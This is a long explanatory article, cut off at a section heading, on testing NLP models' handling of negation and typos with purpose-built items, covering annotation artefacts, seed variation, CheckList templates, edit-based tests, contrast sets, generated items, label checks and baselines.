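# Testing whether a model handles negation, double negation and typos with purpose-built test data

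## What a held-out test score leaves open

A capability test checks whether a machine learning model handles one specific thing its task requires, such as how "not" affects a sentence's meaning, using inputs that people write or edit for that purpose. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs one behaviour at a time, and language researchers adopted the practice after finding that models with high test scores failed on sentences any reader finds easy. Negation, double negation and typos suit this kind of test because the correct behaviour is mostly easy to state. "Not" usually reverses a claim, a second negation often reverses it back, and a misspelt word is still the same word.

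### Training and the held-out test set

A model here is a function that maps an input, such as a product review, to an output, such as the label "positive" or "negative". Developers collect examples, each an input with its right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs match most of the answers. The training distribution is the kinds of input in those examples and the proportions in which they occur.

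Before training, developers set aside some examples as a held-out test set, so that the model can't score well by memorising them. The finished model's accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right. This method assumes that all examples, for training and testing, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate random draw from the same source. If that holds and the test set is large enough, accuracy on it is a good estimate of accuracy on future inputs from that source. But accuracy is an average, and Greer (2022) argues in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* that testing by such averages discourages developers from looking at unusual cases.

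A language model reads and predicts text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it learns to predict missing or following tokens in a very large body of text. Developers can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which many of the older experiments use, needs fine-tuning. With most newer models, a user instead writes a prompt, which is input text that states the task and contains the sentence to judge.

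Research on negation and typos often uses three tasks. In sentiment classification, the model labels a text as favourable or unfavourable. In natural language inference (NLI), it labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. In question answering, the model answers a question, often given with a passage of text.

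### Two models with the same score

Suppose a shop has two sentiment classifiers and 1,000 held-out reviews. In 40 of the reviews, such as "I would not buy this kettle again", deleting the negation would reverse the correct label.

| Reviews | Model A, correct | Model B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 960 others | 883 (92.0%) | 920 (95.8%) |
| 40 that turn on a negation | 37 (92.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| All 1,000 | 920 (92.0%) | 920 (92.0%) |

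Model B does something like weighing favourable words against unfavourable ones, and it ignores "not". It therefore gives the wrong label to all 40 negated reviews, where random guessing would get about 20 right. Its better results on plain reviews happen to offset these errors exactly.

The score of 92.0% is correct. As long as 4% of incoming reviews depend on a negation, the two models will make about the same number of mistakes, and a shop that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either. The difference matters when the share of these reviews changes or when mistakes on them do more harm than others. If 20% of reviews depended on a negation and each model's accuracy on each kind of review stayed the same, model A would score 92.1% and model B 76.7%.

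A keyword search of the held-out test set is a poor way to isolate the reviews that test negation. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2023) searched a validation set of Amazon product reviews for "not" and "n't" and matched 51.6% of it. In most of those reviews, the word presumably does not decide the verdict. At the same rate, 516 reviews in the example would contain the keyword, including all 40 critical ones. If model B gets those 40 wrong and its usual 95.8% of the other 476 right, its accuracy on the 516 is about 88%, which looks like a slight weakness even though it failed every critical review. Picking out the 40 takes a human reader or a very good filter, and even then each review shifts the result by 2.5 percentage points. Writing a few hundred negation items is often an easier way to get a clear answer.

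### Shortcuts

Training can produce a model like B because it rewards right answers regardless of how the model reaches them. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution for a reason unrelated to the concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their effect, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

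The classic case for negation comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), who examined two large NLI data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise in these data sets, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to deny something. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Workers made thousands of such choices, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong indicators of the label "contradiction". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts.

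"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" measures how far the artefacts reach with a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. Natural language inference (NLI) is about the relation between two sentences, so a program that sees only one should do little better than always choosing the most frequent label, which gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI. The classifier got 67.0%. On the two MultiNLI test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most frequent label.

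They then split each test set into "easy" items, which the classifier that saw only the hypothesis had answered correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not, and ran three strong NLI models of the time on both. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't show that any particular answer relied on an artefact, because the easy items also contain legitimate clues. For example, "animal" does follow from "dog". Most of the individual examples are also sound. A sentence containing "nobody" can be a valid contradiction, and the problem is that such sentences seldom carry another label.

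The held-out test set does not protect against this, because the same workers wrote it under the same instructions. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) makes the point that when test data follow the distribution of the training data, a model that exploits artefacts keeps its advantage and the evaluation overestimates it. The problem is worse when only negated items are considered. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that 93% of the hypotheses containing the word "Nobody" in a third of SNLI's training data were contradictions. A model that ignores the premise and always answers "contradiction" would therefore score around 93% on held-out items with that word, and would appear to handle negation very well. Test items in which a negated hypothesis is true are needed to expose such a model.

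*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds the same words in the same data, listing "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top artefact features for contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small reached 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. It proposes measuring a model's achievement from 61.6% rather than from the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

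Replacing the crowd workers with language models has not removed the problem, at least with 2023 models. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A BERT classifier given only the resulting hypotheses labeled between 86% and 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. The give-away words varied by model. In Mistral's data, 94% of the hypotheses containing "not" were contradictions, while the most frequent sign of a contradiction in GPT-4's data was the word "swimming". A new training set is likely to contain new shortcuts, and researchers have begun to automate the search for them. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes surface patterns in the training texts, each with a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern.

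### Underspecification

A shortcut in the training data doesn't determine how a model trained on it will behave. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) includes an NLI item with the premise "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn" and the hypothesis that Severn said the people were not welcome there. The right label is "entailment", and all 100 models in the study chose it, so none of them applied the rule that "not" means contradiction, at least on this item. But four of the hypothesis's eight words, including "not", also occur in the premise. Entailed pairs in the training data tend to share many words, so the models could have chosen the right label by counting shared words rather than by understanding negation.

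D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good accuracy on held-out data. They distinguish this from the case in which a model needs a shortcut to get the best score, where retraining should reproduce the same defect. In an underspecified process, a model with the right behaviour may also reach the top score, but nothing in the process favours it over the others. Which model training returns depends on the random seed, a number that fixes such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

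D'Amour and colleagues varied only the seed in their language experiment. They pretrained the large version of BERT (340 million parameters) five times on the same Wikipedia and book text, then fine-tuned each of the five on MultiNLI 20 times, which gave 100 models. Accuracy ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4% on one standard test set and from 83.8% to 84.7% on the other. They then ran all 100 models on what they call stress tests, sets of inputs designed to probe particular behaviours. Most of these tests came from a suite by Naik and colleagues (2018), who altered existing NLI items, for instance by introducing spelling errors. The suite also has a negation test. The models differed far more on most of the stress tests than on the standard test sets.

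They also checked whether models with higher held-out accuracy had higher stress-test scores, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 and 0.43 for the two versions of the spelling test, and 0.17 and 0.09 for negation, both too small to distinguish from zero. Picking the model with the best held-out accuracy would therefore have helped somewhat with typos and hardly at all with negation. Ranks on the negation and spelling tests were also only weakly correlated with each other (0.3 to 0.4), so one test can't replace the other.

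Models with nearly the same held-out score can differ widely on purpose-built items. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples, which is less than D'Amour and colleagues varied. Accuracy on the standard MultiNLI items ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Other items swap the subject and object of the premise, so that the hypothesis no longer follows (a cook who thanks a driver may get no thanks in return). On these, the models' scores ran from 0% to 66.2%. But the models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in the same purpose-built data set.

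Later results are also mixed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) again reports significant variation between fine-tuning seeds, both in overall scores and in the answers to individual items. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found much less. It compared three training seeds on minimal pairs (here, pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical) over 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020 and a mean of 0.061, and the few phenomena with larger gaps also tended to have low accuracy. Testing three seeds will miss extremes that testing a hundred would find, and the scale is designed to shrink differences near chance. Even with these limits, the results are evidence against assuming that every behaviour varies widely between seeds.

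It is hard to know how much of this carries over to the largest current models, because repeated training is expensive and the research has used small ones. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pretraining runs for studying seed effects in *PolyPythias*, none of them of a model with more than 410 million parameters. I would not expect anyone to train a frontier model a hundred times for this purpose. D'Amour and colleagues advise reading a stress-test result as a statement about one trained model, not about its architecture or learning algorithm. Whether or not the findings carry over, someone choosing a model therefore still needs to test each new version, even if the previous one did well.

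### Capabilities and failure rates

If two rules fit the held-out data equally well, the reason for preferring one has to come from people who know what the task requires. A capability is a behaviour that the task requires, stated precisely enough to test. For example, adding "not" to a favourable sentence should make the predicted sentiment less favourable, and swapping two letters in a word should not change the label. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Machine Learning in Production course, describes capabilities as partial specifications, "given beyond training data", that encode domain knowledge. Suggested sources of that knowledge include linguistic theory, product requirements, past mistakes and observation of people who do the task. CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, popularised the idea in language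 research.

A capability is only a partial specification because it covers one aspect of correct behaviour and may have exceptions. The rule that a negation reverses the verdict holds for many sentences, but "The hotel is not perfect" can close a very favourable review. A full specification is normally out of reach. Kästner (2025) explains in *Machine Learning in Production* that developers turn to machine learning precisely where they do not know how to write down the mapping from inputs to outputs. They can say that a program should transcribe a recording, but they cannot state the rules for doing it. A capability supplies a piece of the missing specification that is small enough to check.

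Testing a model for a capability also calls for a different standard from the one programmers apply to ordinary code, where one wrong output from a tax calculator proves a bug. Yang and colleagues point out that a learned model generalises from observations, so its developers expect occasional mistakes, and a single mistake related to a capability is not enough to call the model defective. They measure the degree to which a model has a capability by its failure rate, the share of test items on which it does not behave as expected. A single error on "I would not buy this kettle again" might be caused by something other than the negation, such as an unfamiliar product name, but errors on nearly all such sentences point to the negation as the cause.

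The rate needs something to stand next to. In the shop example, model A fails on 3 of the 40 negated reviews, or 7.5%, and on 77 of the other 960, or 8.0%. Its errors on negation are what one would expect from its errors in general, and there is no sign of a special weakness. Model B fails on 100% of the negated reviews and 4.2% of the rest. What rate is acceptable depends on the use. A 7.5% failure rate may be harmless in a monthly summary of customer opinion, and intolerable in a program that has to tell "allergic to penicillin" from "not allergic to penicillin" in a medical record. (Whether a low failure rate also forecasts good accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text is a separate question, which Yang and colleagues put to 100 sentiment models.)

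On this approach, a model has learned a concept if it behaves correctly across forms, contexts and wordings that it did not see in training. For negation, the forms include "not", "never", "nobody" and the prefix "un-"; the contexts include a product review, a pair of NLI sentences and a question; and the wordings are the other words around the negation. A model can meet this definition partly, because it may fail less often on some forms than on others. The definition is also hard to apply strictly to a language model pretrained on much of the web, since outsiders can rarely establish what the pretraining text contained. The usual compromise is to test the model on newly written items.

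The definition concerns the model's behaviour, not its internal workings. There is some evidence that models can behave alike but work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined versions of one very small language model that differed only in their random seed. Their ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but the components most involved in it were in different layers of the network. Two models that pass the same test by different internal means both count as having learned the concept if they keep passing when the wording changes. A model that gets "not good" right in film reviews but goes wrong on "never works", or on "not" in a question, has learned something narrower than negation.

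## How test items are made and checked

Testing how widely a model handles negation requires items that deliberately vary the form, context and wording. The Machine Learning in Production slides list five sources: templates, edits of existing inputs, crowd workers, selections from existing test data, and language models. These sources differ greatly in cost, and each tends to produce its own kind of faulty item. Even a perfect model fails items with wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels is the minimum failure rate to expect.

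### Planning the tests

People who write test items without a plan mostly test what comes to mind first. To counter this, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposes CheckList, a matrix that the tester fills in. Each row is a capability, each column is a type of test, and a cell can hold several tests or none. The paper suggests starting with ten rows: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. It advises testers to add rows for their own task.

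The columns are three test types:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known answers that checks one behaviour. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "The food is not poor" positive or neutral.
- In an invariance test, the tester edits an input in a way that should leave the answer alone. If "no thanks" in a tweet to an airline becomes "no thakns", the predicted sentiment should stay the same.
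- In a directional test, the edit should move the answer in a stated direction. After the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline, the sentiment should not come out more positive than before.

Invariance and directional tests need a tolerance, because a model's probabilities shift a little after almost any edit. Ribeiro and colleagues count an invariance failure only if the predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. They count a directional failure if the probability moves by more than 0.1 in the wrong direction.

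One capability can have tests in all three columns. For negation, a shop could check that the model rates "I would not buy this kettle again" as negative, that changing "is not" to "isn't" doesn't change the result, and that inserting "not" into a favourable sentence lowers the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with only two labels, "positive" and "negative". The failure rates, in per cent, are now history:

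| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| One pair of neighbouring characters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

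Some of these failure rates are hard to interpret without a control. BERT and RoBERTa failed on nearly all negated neutral sentences, but they also failed on 94.6% and 81.8% of plain neutral ones, such as "The company is Australian", because their training data had no neutral label. Amazon's service failed on only 4.8% of the plain sentences but 74.2% of the negated ones, so negation seems to be the cause of its failures. The typo rates are low partly because some swaps changed words that don't affect the sentiment, as when "@JetBlue" became "@JeBtlue".

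Two user studies examined whether CheckList helps people find faults. In one, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service spent about five hours using it. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation. It drafted about 30 tests, implemented about 20 and found many faults it had not known about. It also thought of cases the researchers had missed, such as negation expressed without using a word like "not" ("I wish it was good"). This study had no comparison group.

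The other study did. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with some training in language technology two hours to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. A third of them got no guidance, a third got the list of capabilities, and a third got the list and the template tool. The averages per person were:

| | No guidance | List | List and templates |
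|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list. Templates multiplied the number of items per test by forty but raised the faults found only from 5.5 to 6.2, a small difference for groups of six. Nobody in the group without guidance tested negation. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, but someone who had written none of the tests later gave nearly the same ratings overall.

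### Selecting existing data by keyword

The quickest method is to search labelled data for "not", "never" and similar words. This takes minutes and yields real text that people have already labelled.

The usual problem with searching existing data for negation words is that the word often doesn't decide the answer, as with the Amazon reviews, where "not" or "n't" matched about half of the set. Ribeiro and colleagues found that 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain negation, and that BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. Yet the same BERT failed on 84.8% of sentences with the negation at the end, a weakness those accuracy figures don't reveal. A search also misses sentences such as "I wish it was good", and it keeps whatever artefacts the data set has. It works better as a first step, after which a person reads the matches and keeps or edits those whose answer depends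 on the negation.

### Filling templates

A template is a sentence with slots, and a program fills the slots with every combination of entries from the tester's lists. CheckList's example for negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". Suppose the lists are as follows:

- NEGATION: "didn't", "don't", "can't say I", "wouldn't say I", "never"
- POS_VERB: "love", "like", "enjoy", "admire", "appreciate", "recommend"
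- THING: "food", "flight", "service" and seven other nouns

This gives 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 items, with only five forms of negation among them. Ten more nouns would bring the total to 600 and add nothing about negation. A model that always fails on "can't say I" and never on the other forms has a failure rate of 20%, and so does a model that fails on a random fifth of the items. To tell them apart, the tester has to report the rate for each filler. (The 300 items are also far from 300 independent observations, which affects the error bars.)

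One bad filler word spoils many items. "I never like the flight" is odd English for a review, and "never" occurs in 60 items. "I didn't recommend the food" doesn't necessarily mean that the speaker disliked it, since they may not have been asked, and "recommend" occurs in 50 items. Both faults are easy to find by reading the 30 combinations of negation and verb with a single noun.

All 300 items also have the same expected answer, "negative", so a model that always answers "negative" passes the whole test. Ribeiro and colleagues' results on the Quora task illustrate the risk. RoBERTa never failed on pairs such as "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?", which differ in meaning. But it failed on 88.6% of pairs such as "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?", which mean the same. RoBERTa may have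 scored perfectly on the first set only because it treated "not" as a sign that the questions differ.

Fillers can also cause failures unrelated to the capability being tested. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT question-answering model contexts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time, but it failed only 3.2% of the time when the man was the doctor and the woman was not. With "secretary" the pattern reversed, and the failure rates were 4.0% and 60.5%. A tester who used only one arrangement would have badly misjudged how well the model handles negation. Each name should therefore appear equally often in each position.

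Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) report in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* that writing five to seven templates takes an hour, and that a full set of 18 to 25 takes one person between half a day and two days. CheckList's software makes it faster to build the word lists that fill the templates by using a language model to suggest words for a gap in a sentence. For "I really ___ the flight" it suggests "enjoyed", "liked" and "loved", but also "regret", so a person still has to sort the suggestions.

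Bhatt and colleagues also measured how much failure rates vary with who writes the templates. Five people used the same written guidelines to test the same classifier for offensive content. Its overall failure rate was 38.0% on one person's templates and 20.1% on another's, with the other three in between. The sets covered the capabilities in different proportions, which may explain some of the spread, but the gap on negation alone is even wider. The model failed on 32% to 46% of the items in each of the four negation categories of the first set, and on 2.6% of the negation items in the second. Because the failure rate depends partly on who writes the templates, it is worth having at least two people write them separately and reporting their results side by side.

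### Editing existing inputs

Invariance and directional tests can start from any text, labelled or not. Let f be the model, x an input, g an edit and h the change of answer that the edit should bring about. The model passes on x if

f(g(x)) = h(f(x)).

For a typo, h leaves the answer unchanged, so the condition is f(g(x)) = f(x). When a negation is inserted into a review and the only possible answers are "positive" and "negative", h swaps the two.

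Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know the right output but know how two outputs should relate. Suppose the rule is that adding "not" reverses the label, and a model labels both "The kettle is quiet" and "The kettle is not quiet" positive. If the rule holds for this sentence, at least one label is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. A program can therefore run the test on thousands of unlabelled reviews.

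Passing an invariance or reversal test proves less than passing a test with known answers. A model that answers "positive" to everything passes every invariance test, and a model that swaps the two labels passes the reversal test. The test set therefore also needs some items with known answers.

A failure can mislead too, because the rule may not hold for a particular sentence. The Machine Learning in Production slides use the replacement of "is" by "is not" as their example of g, with h reversing the answer. A few invented sentences show where that breaks down:

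| Before | After | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel is perfect. | The hotel is not perfect. | The review may still be favourable. |
| The kettle is blue. | The kettle is not blue. | Neither version expresses an opinion. |
| It is slow, but it is worth every penny. | It is not slow, but it is not worth every penny. | The program negates both halves. |
| If it is faulty, they replace it at once. | If it is not faulty, they replace it at once. | The result makes no sense. |

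The tester can avoid some of these false alarms with a weaker rule that only requires a negation added to a favourable sentence to lower the probability of "positive", rather than reverse the prediction. This avoids the false alarm in the perfect hotel example but not in the blue kettle one, and the tester has to know in advance which sentences are favourable.

One study measured how often such tests raise false alarms on language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review of 1,024 papers that yielded 191 edit rules for language tasks. The researchers implemented 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for individual rules. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a fuller account of the study, reports that the researchers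 checked 967 of these violations by hand (937 in the 2026 article) and judged 62% to be real faults. Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms.

If 62% held for all violations, the true failure rate would be around 11% instead of 18%. This correction is rough because the researchers sampled every combination of model, task and rule equally. Testing with labelled data found more faults overall, but edit tests found some faults that it missed. Edit tests are therefore good for finding problems, but a failure rate from them should be reported with a hand-checked sample.

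### Asking people to write or change texts

A person can make an edit that fits the sentence, which a search-and-replace program cannot. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the creators of a data set make small changes to items in its test set, usually so that the right answer changes. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The small edits keep the quirks of the original, so a model that relies on those quirks will tend to give the old answer to the new question.

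Gardner and colleagues edited test items from ten data sets. Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, while edits for a grammatical parsing task took 15 minutes each. They recommend that experts rather than crowd workers write the edits, because it is hard to explain to an outsider what the data set is meant to test. They also advise against consulting a model while writing, because the items would then be tailored to that model's weaknesses. The writer should record which phenomenon each edit targets, so that negation errors can be counted separately.

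On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited texts, and BERT labelled both versions correctly for 77.8% of the pairs. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. The largest drop was 25.7 points, on a reading task that involves arithmetic.

Such drops could also mean that the new items are harder or have worse labels. To check this, the researchers answered items from four of the data sets, each working only on items someone else had written. On film reviews they scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, so harder items or worse labels do not explain BERT's drop of almost ten points. On a task that involves identifying whom a phrase refers to, the researchers' scores dropped by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, which suggests that the items caused some of the model's drop.

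The usual problem with human edits is that they change more than one thing. In one of the film reviews, the writer replaced "promising" with "perfect" and "copious" with "hilarious", and rewrote the verdict at the end. If a model gets such a pair wrong, the tester can't tell which change it missed. Tests of negation need stricter minimal pairs, in which the writer only adds or removes the negation.

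### Generating items with a language model

Language models can write large sets of fluent items quickly. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite hypotheses from the SNLI test set so that the label changed, and obtained 3,000 items in 90 minutes. At Gardner and colleagues' pace, a person would write 30 to 90 in that time. The model ELECTRA-Small scored 89.0% on the ordinary test set and 83.2% on the new items.

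The 5.8-point drop is hard to interpret because Lin reviewed a random 10% of the items by hand and found them consistently good, but gives no error rate. If 5% of the new labels were wrong, those errors alone would explain most of the drop. It would have helped to report how many items were reviewed and how many had errors. For example, finding no errors in 300 items would put the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

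A common safeguard is to have a model label the items a second time without seeing the intended label. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, asked Qwen3.8-27B to write ten texts per label and gave it hints, for example that each text must contain a negation. They then had the same model label the texts in a fresh call and discarded every text whose two labels differed. This kept 106 of 111 texts for sentiment (95.5%) but only 229 of 477 for message urgency (48.0%). They note that the filter also removes hard but valid items and cannot catch a mistake the model makes both times. A test that uses these labels therefore measures agreement with Qwen, which may be wrong.

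Using more models as checkers doesn't fully solve this. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.1, judged whether labels were valid. They unanimously recognised about 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones, and no model caught another 26% of the invalid labels. Newer models may do better, but assuming so without a human check would be unwise.

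Human checks sometimes find very few errors. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one author labelled 420 items that language models had generated or verified, without seeing the automatic labels. The author's labels differed from the automatic ones on 42 items, but only one of these differences (0.24% of all items) was an automatic labelling error. Others came from ambiguous items or from a program misreading a response. This result comes from one auditor, covers tasks other than negation, and doesn't transfer to a new set of items. Together with the 48% in Khan and L's urgency category, it suggests that quality depends heavily on how clear-cut the question is.

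*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to generate ideas for test items, but people decide the correct labels. Llama 2 7B wrote 100,000 sentences, each continuing five words from a film review. Llama 2 and the sentiment classifier under test then labelled every sentence, and the researchers kept the 10,000 on which the two differed most. People looked for patterns in these sentences and turned the patterns into templates with known answers.

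The search found wordings that a tester might not think of. The two classifiers, one based on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and one on RoBERTa, were almost always right on sentences like "This book is not awful" (99.8% and 100%), but scored 46.9% and 70.5% on sentences like "I don't think this book is awful". The search cannot find errors that the language model and the classifier share, and the people found irony and similes that they could not turn into templates. Because the search deliberately looks for failures, its results don't measure how often a classifier fails on ordinary text.

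Generated text also contains words that give away the label. Proebsting and Poliak found that "swimming" was one such word in GPT-4's contradictions. Checking only the labels will not reveal these words.

### Checking labels and wording

The first check is to have two or three people who did not write the items label them independently, in random order, without seeing the intended answers. These labelers should also be able to choose "unclear". For an edit test, they see both versions of an item and say whether and how the answer changes.

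Raw agreement between two people can be misleading, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose they agree on 90% of items. If both use "positive" and "negative" equally often, p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.8, which is good. If both label 95% of the items negative, p_e is 0.905 and κ is about −0.05, no better than chance. The tester would therefore learn almost nothing from agreement on the 300-item template, where every intended answer is "negative".

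Even careful labelling leaves some disagreement. In a second check for MIRROR, five people labelled 600 items and were unanimous on 85.5% of them. Kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.765 to 0.916. Removing contested items from the main test makes sense, but it also makes the test easier, so the tester should report how many were removed and score them separately.

Sometimes the label set causes the disagreement. "The food is not poor" may be faint praise or no praise, and CheckList accepts both "positive" and "neutral" for it. If a test offers only "positive" and "negative", people have to pick one and may not agree.

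The next check is whether the sentences are grammatical and whether anyone would write them. This needs a separate question, because a sentence can be odd and still have an obvious label. If a model fails on "I never like the flight", the cause may be the odd wording and not the negation. Readers should therefore rate naturalness without regard to the answer. For typo items they rate the text before the edit and then confirm that the misspelt word is still recognisable. (What kinds of typo to generate is a question of its own.)

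### Partial-input baselines

A set of items can have correct labels and natural wording and still fail to test the concept. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that labels derived from how an item was generated can be correct but useless for validation if they can be predicted without using the concept.

A partial-input baseline tests for this. The tester removes the part of the input needed to know the answer, trains a simple classifier on the rest, and measures its accuracy on unseen items. If the items are sound, the classifier should score at chance. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone, is one such baseline and scored far above chance. Gardner and colleagues mention some of the words responsible, such as "sleeping", "tv" and "cat", which almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples.

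For a negation test with single sentences, two baselines are useful: one that sees everything except the negation cue, and one that sees only whether there is a cue. Adding plain sentences such as "I love the food" to the 300 negated ones does not satisfy the second, because every sentence with a cue is then negative and every sentence without one is positive. The test needs four groups of equal size:

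| | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable verb | "I love the food": negative? No | "I didn't love the food": negative? Yes |
| Unfavourable verb | "I hate the food": negative? Yes | "I didn't hate the food": negative? No |

The model is asked whether the sentence is negative in sentiment, which avoids having to decide if "I didn't hate the food" is positive or neutral. A classifier that uses only the verb gets 50% accuracy, as does one that uses only the presence of a negation. Minimal pairs with opposite answers also limit the verb-only classifier to 50%. The two sentences are identical apart from the negation, so this classifier gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right.

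In a small set, a baseline can score somewhat above 50% by luck. To see how high it could score by luck alone, the tester can shuffle the labels many times, retrain the baseline each time and compare the real score with the scores from the shuffled labels.

If a classifier that reads only the hypothesis scores at chance, that rules out only the shortcuts it could find in the hypothesis. It cannot use the rule that two sentences with many shared words are an entailment, which may have helped the models of McCoy and colleagues, because applying that rule requires both sentences. For sentence pairs, it is worth adding a baseline that is given only the number of shared words.

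### Duplicates of public data

The last check is for items the model may have seen in training. Ribeiro and colleagues released their tests publicly, and most of the well-known NLI and sentiment sets are on the web, so a newer model may have memorized some of the answers.

A program can easily find exact copies. To find near copies, Khan and L took every five-character sequence in each text and computed the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. For each test item, they looked up the most similar training example. The median similarity was between 0.08 and 0.15, depending on the test set, and on average 0.1% of items reached 0.5. Accuracy on the items with low similarity was the same as overall, so they found no sign that memorising similar training examples had raised the scores.

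By this measure, "I didn't love the food" and "I didn't love the flight" share 15 of 23 sequences, a similarity of 0.65. Reusing CheckList's template with new nouns therefore still produces near copies of published items. The measure can underrate the similarity of paraphrases, which can have the same content but share hardly any sequences.

The comparison also requires access to the training data. If the model's developer doesn't disclose it, an outside tester can compare the items only with public data sets. Beyond that, the best protection is to write new sentences and keep them offline until testing is finished. If the tester sends them to a model through a company's servers, it also helps to check that the company doesn't train on customers' submissions.

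## Testing single negation

Before writing negation items, a tester has to determine what each negated sentence commits its speaker to. This depends on the negation cue, which is the word or affix that expresses negation (such as "not", "never" or "un-"), and on its scope, which is the part of the sentence whose meaning the cue reverses. In "The kettle is quiet but not cheap", the scope of "not" is "cheap", so the kettle is still quiet. A model that labels the kettle as not quiet has detected the cue but identified the wrong scope.

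### Kinds of negation and the answers they require

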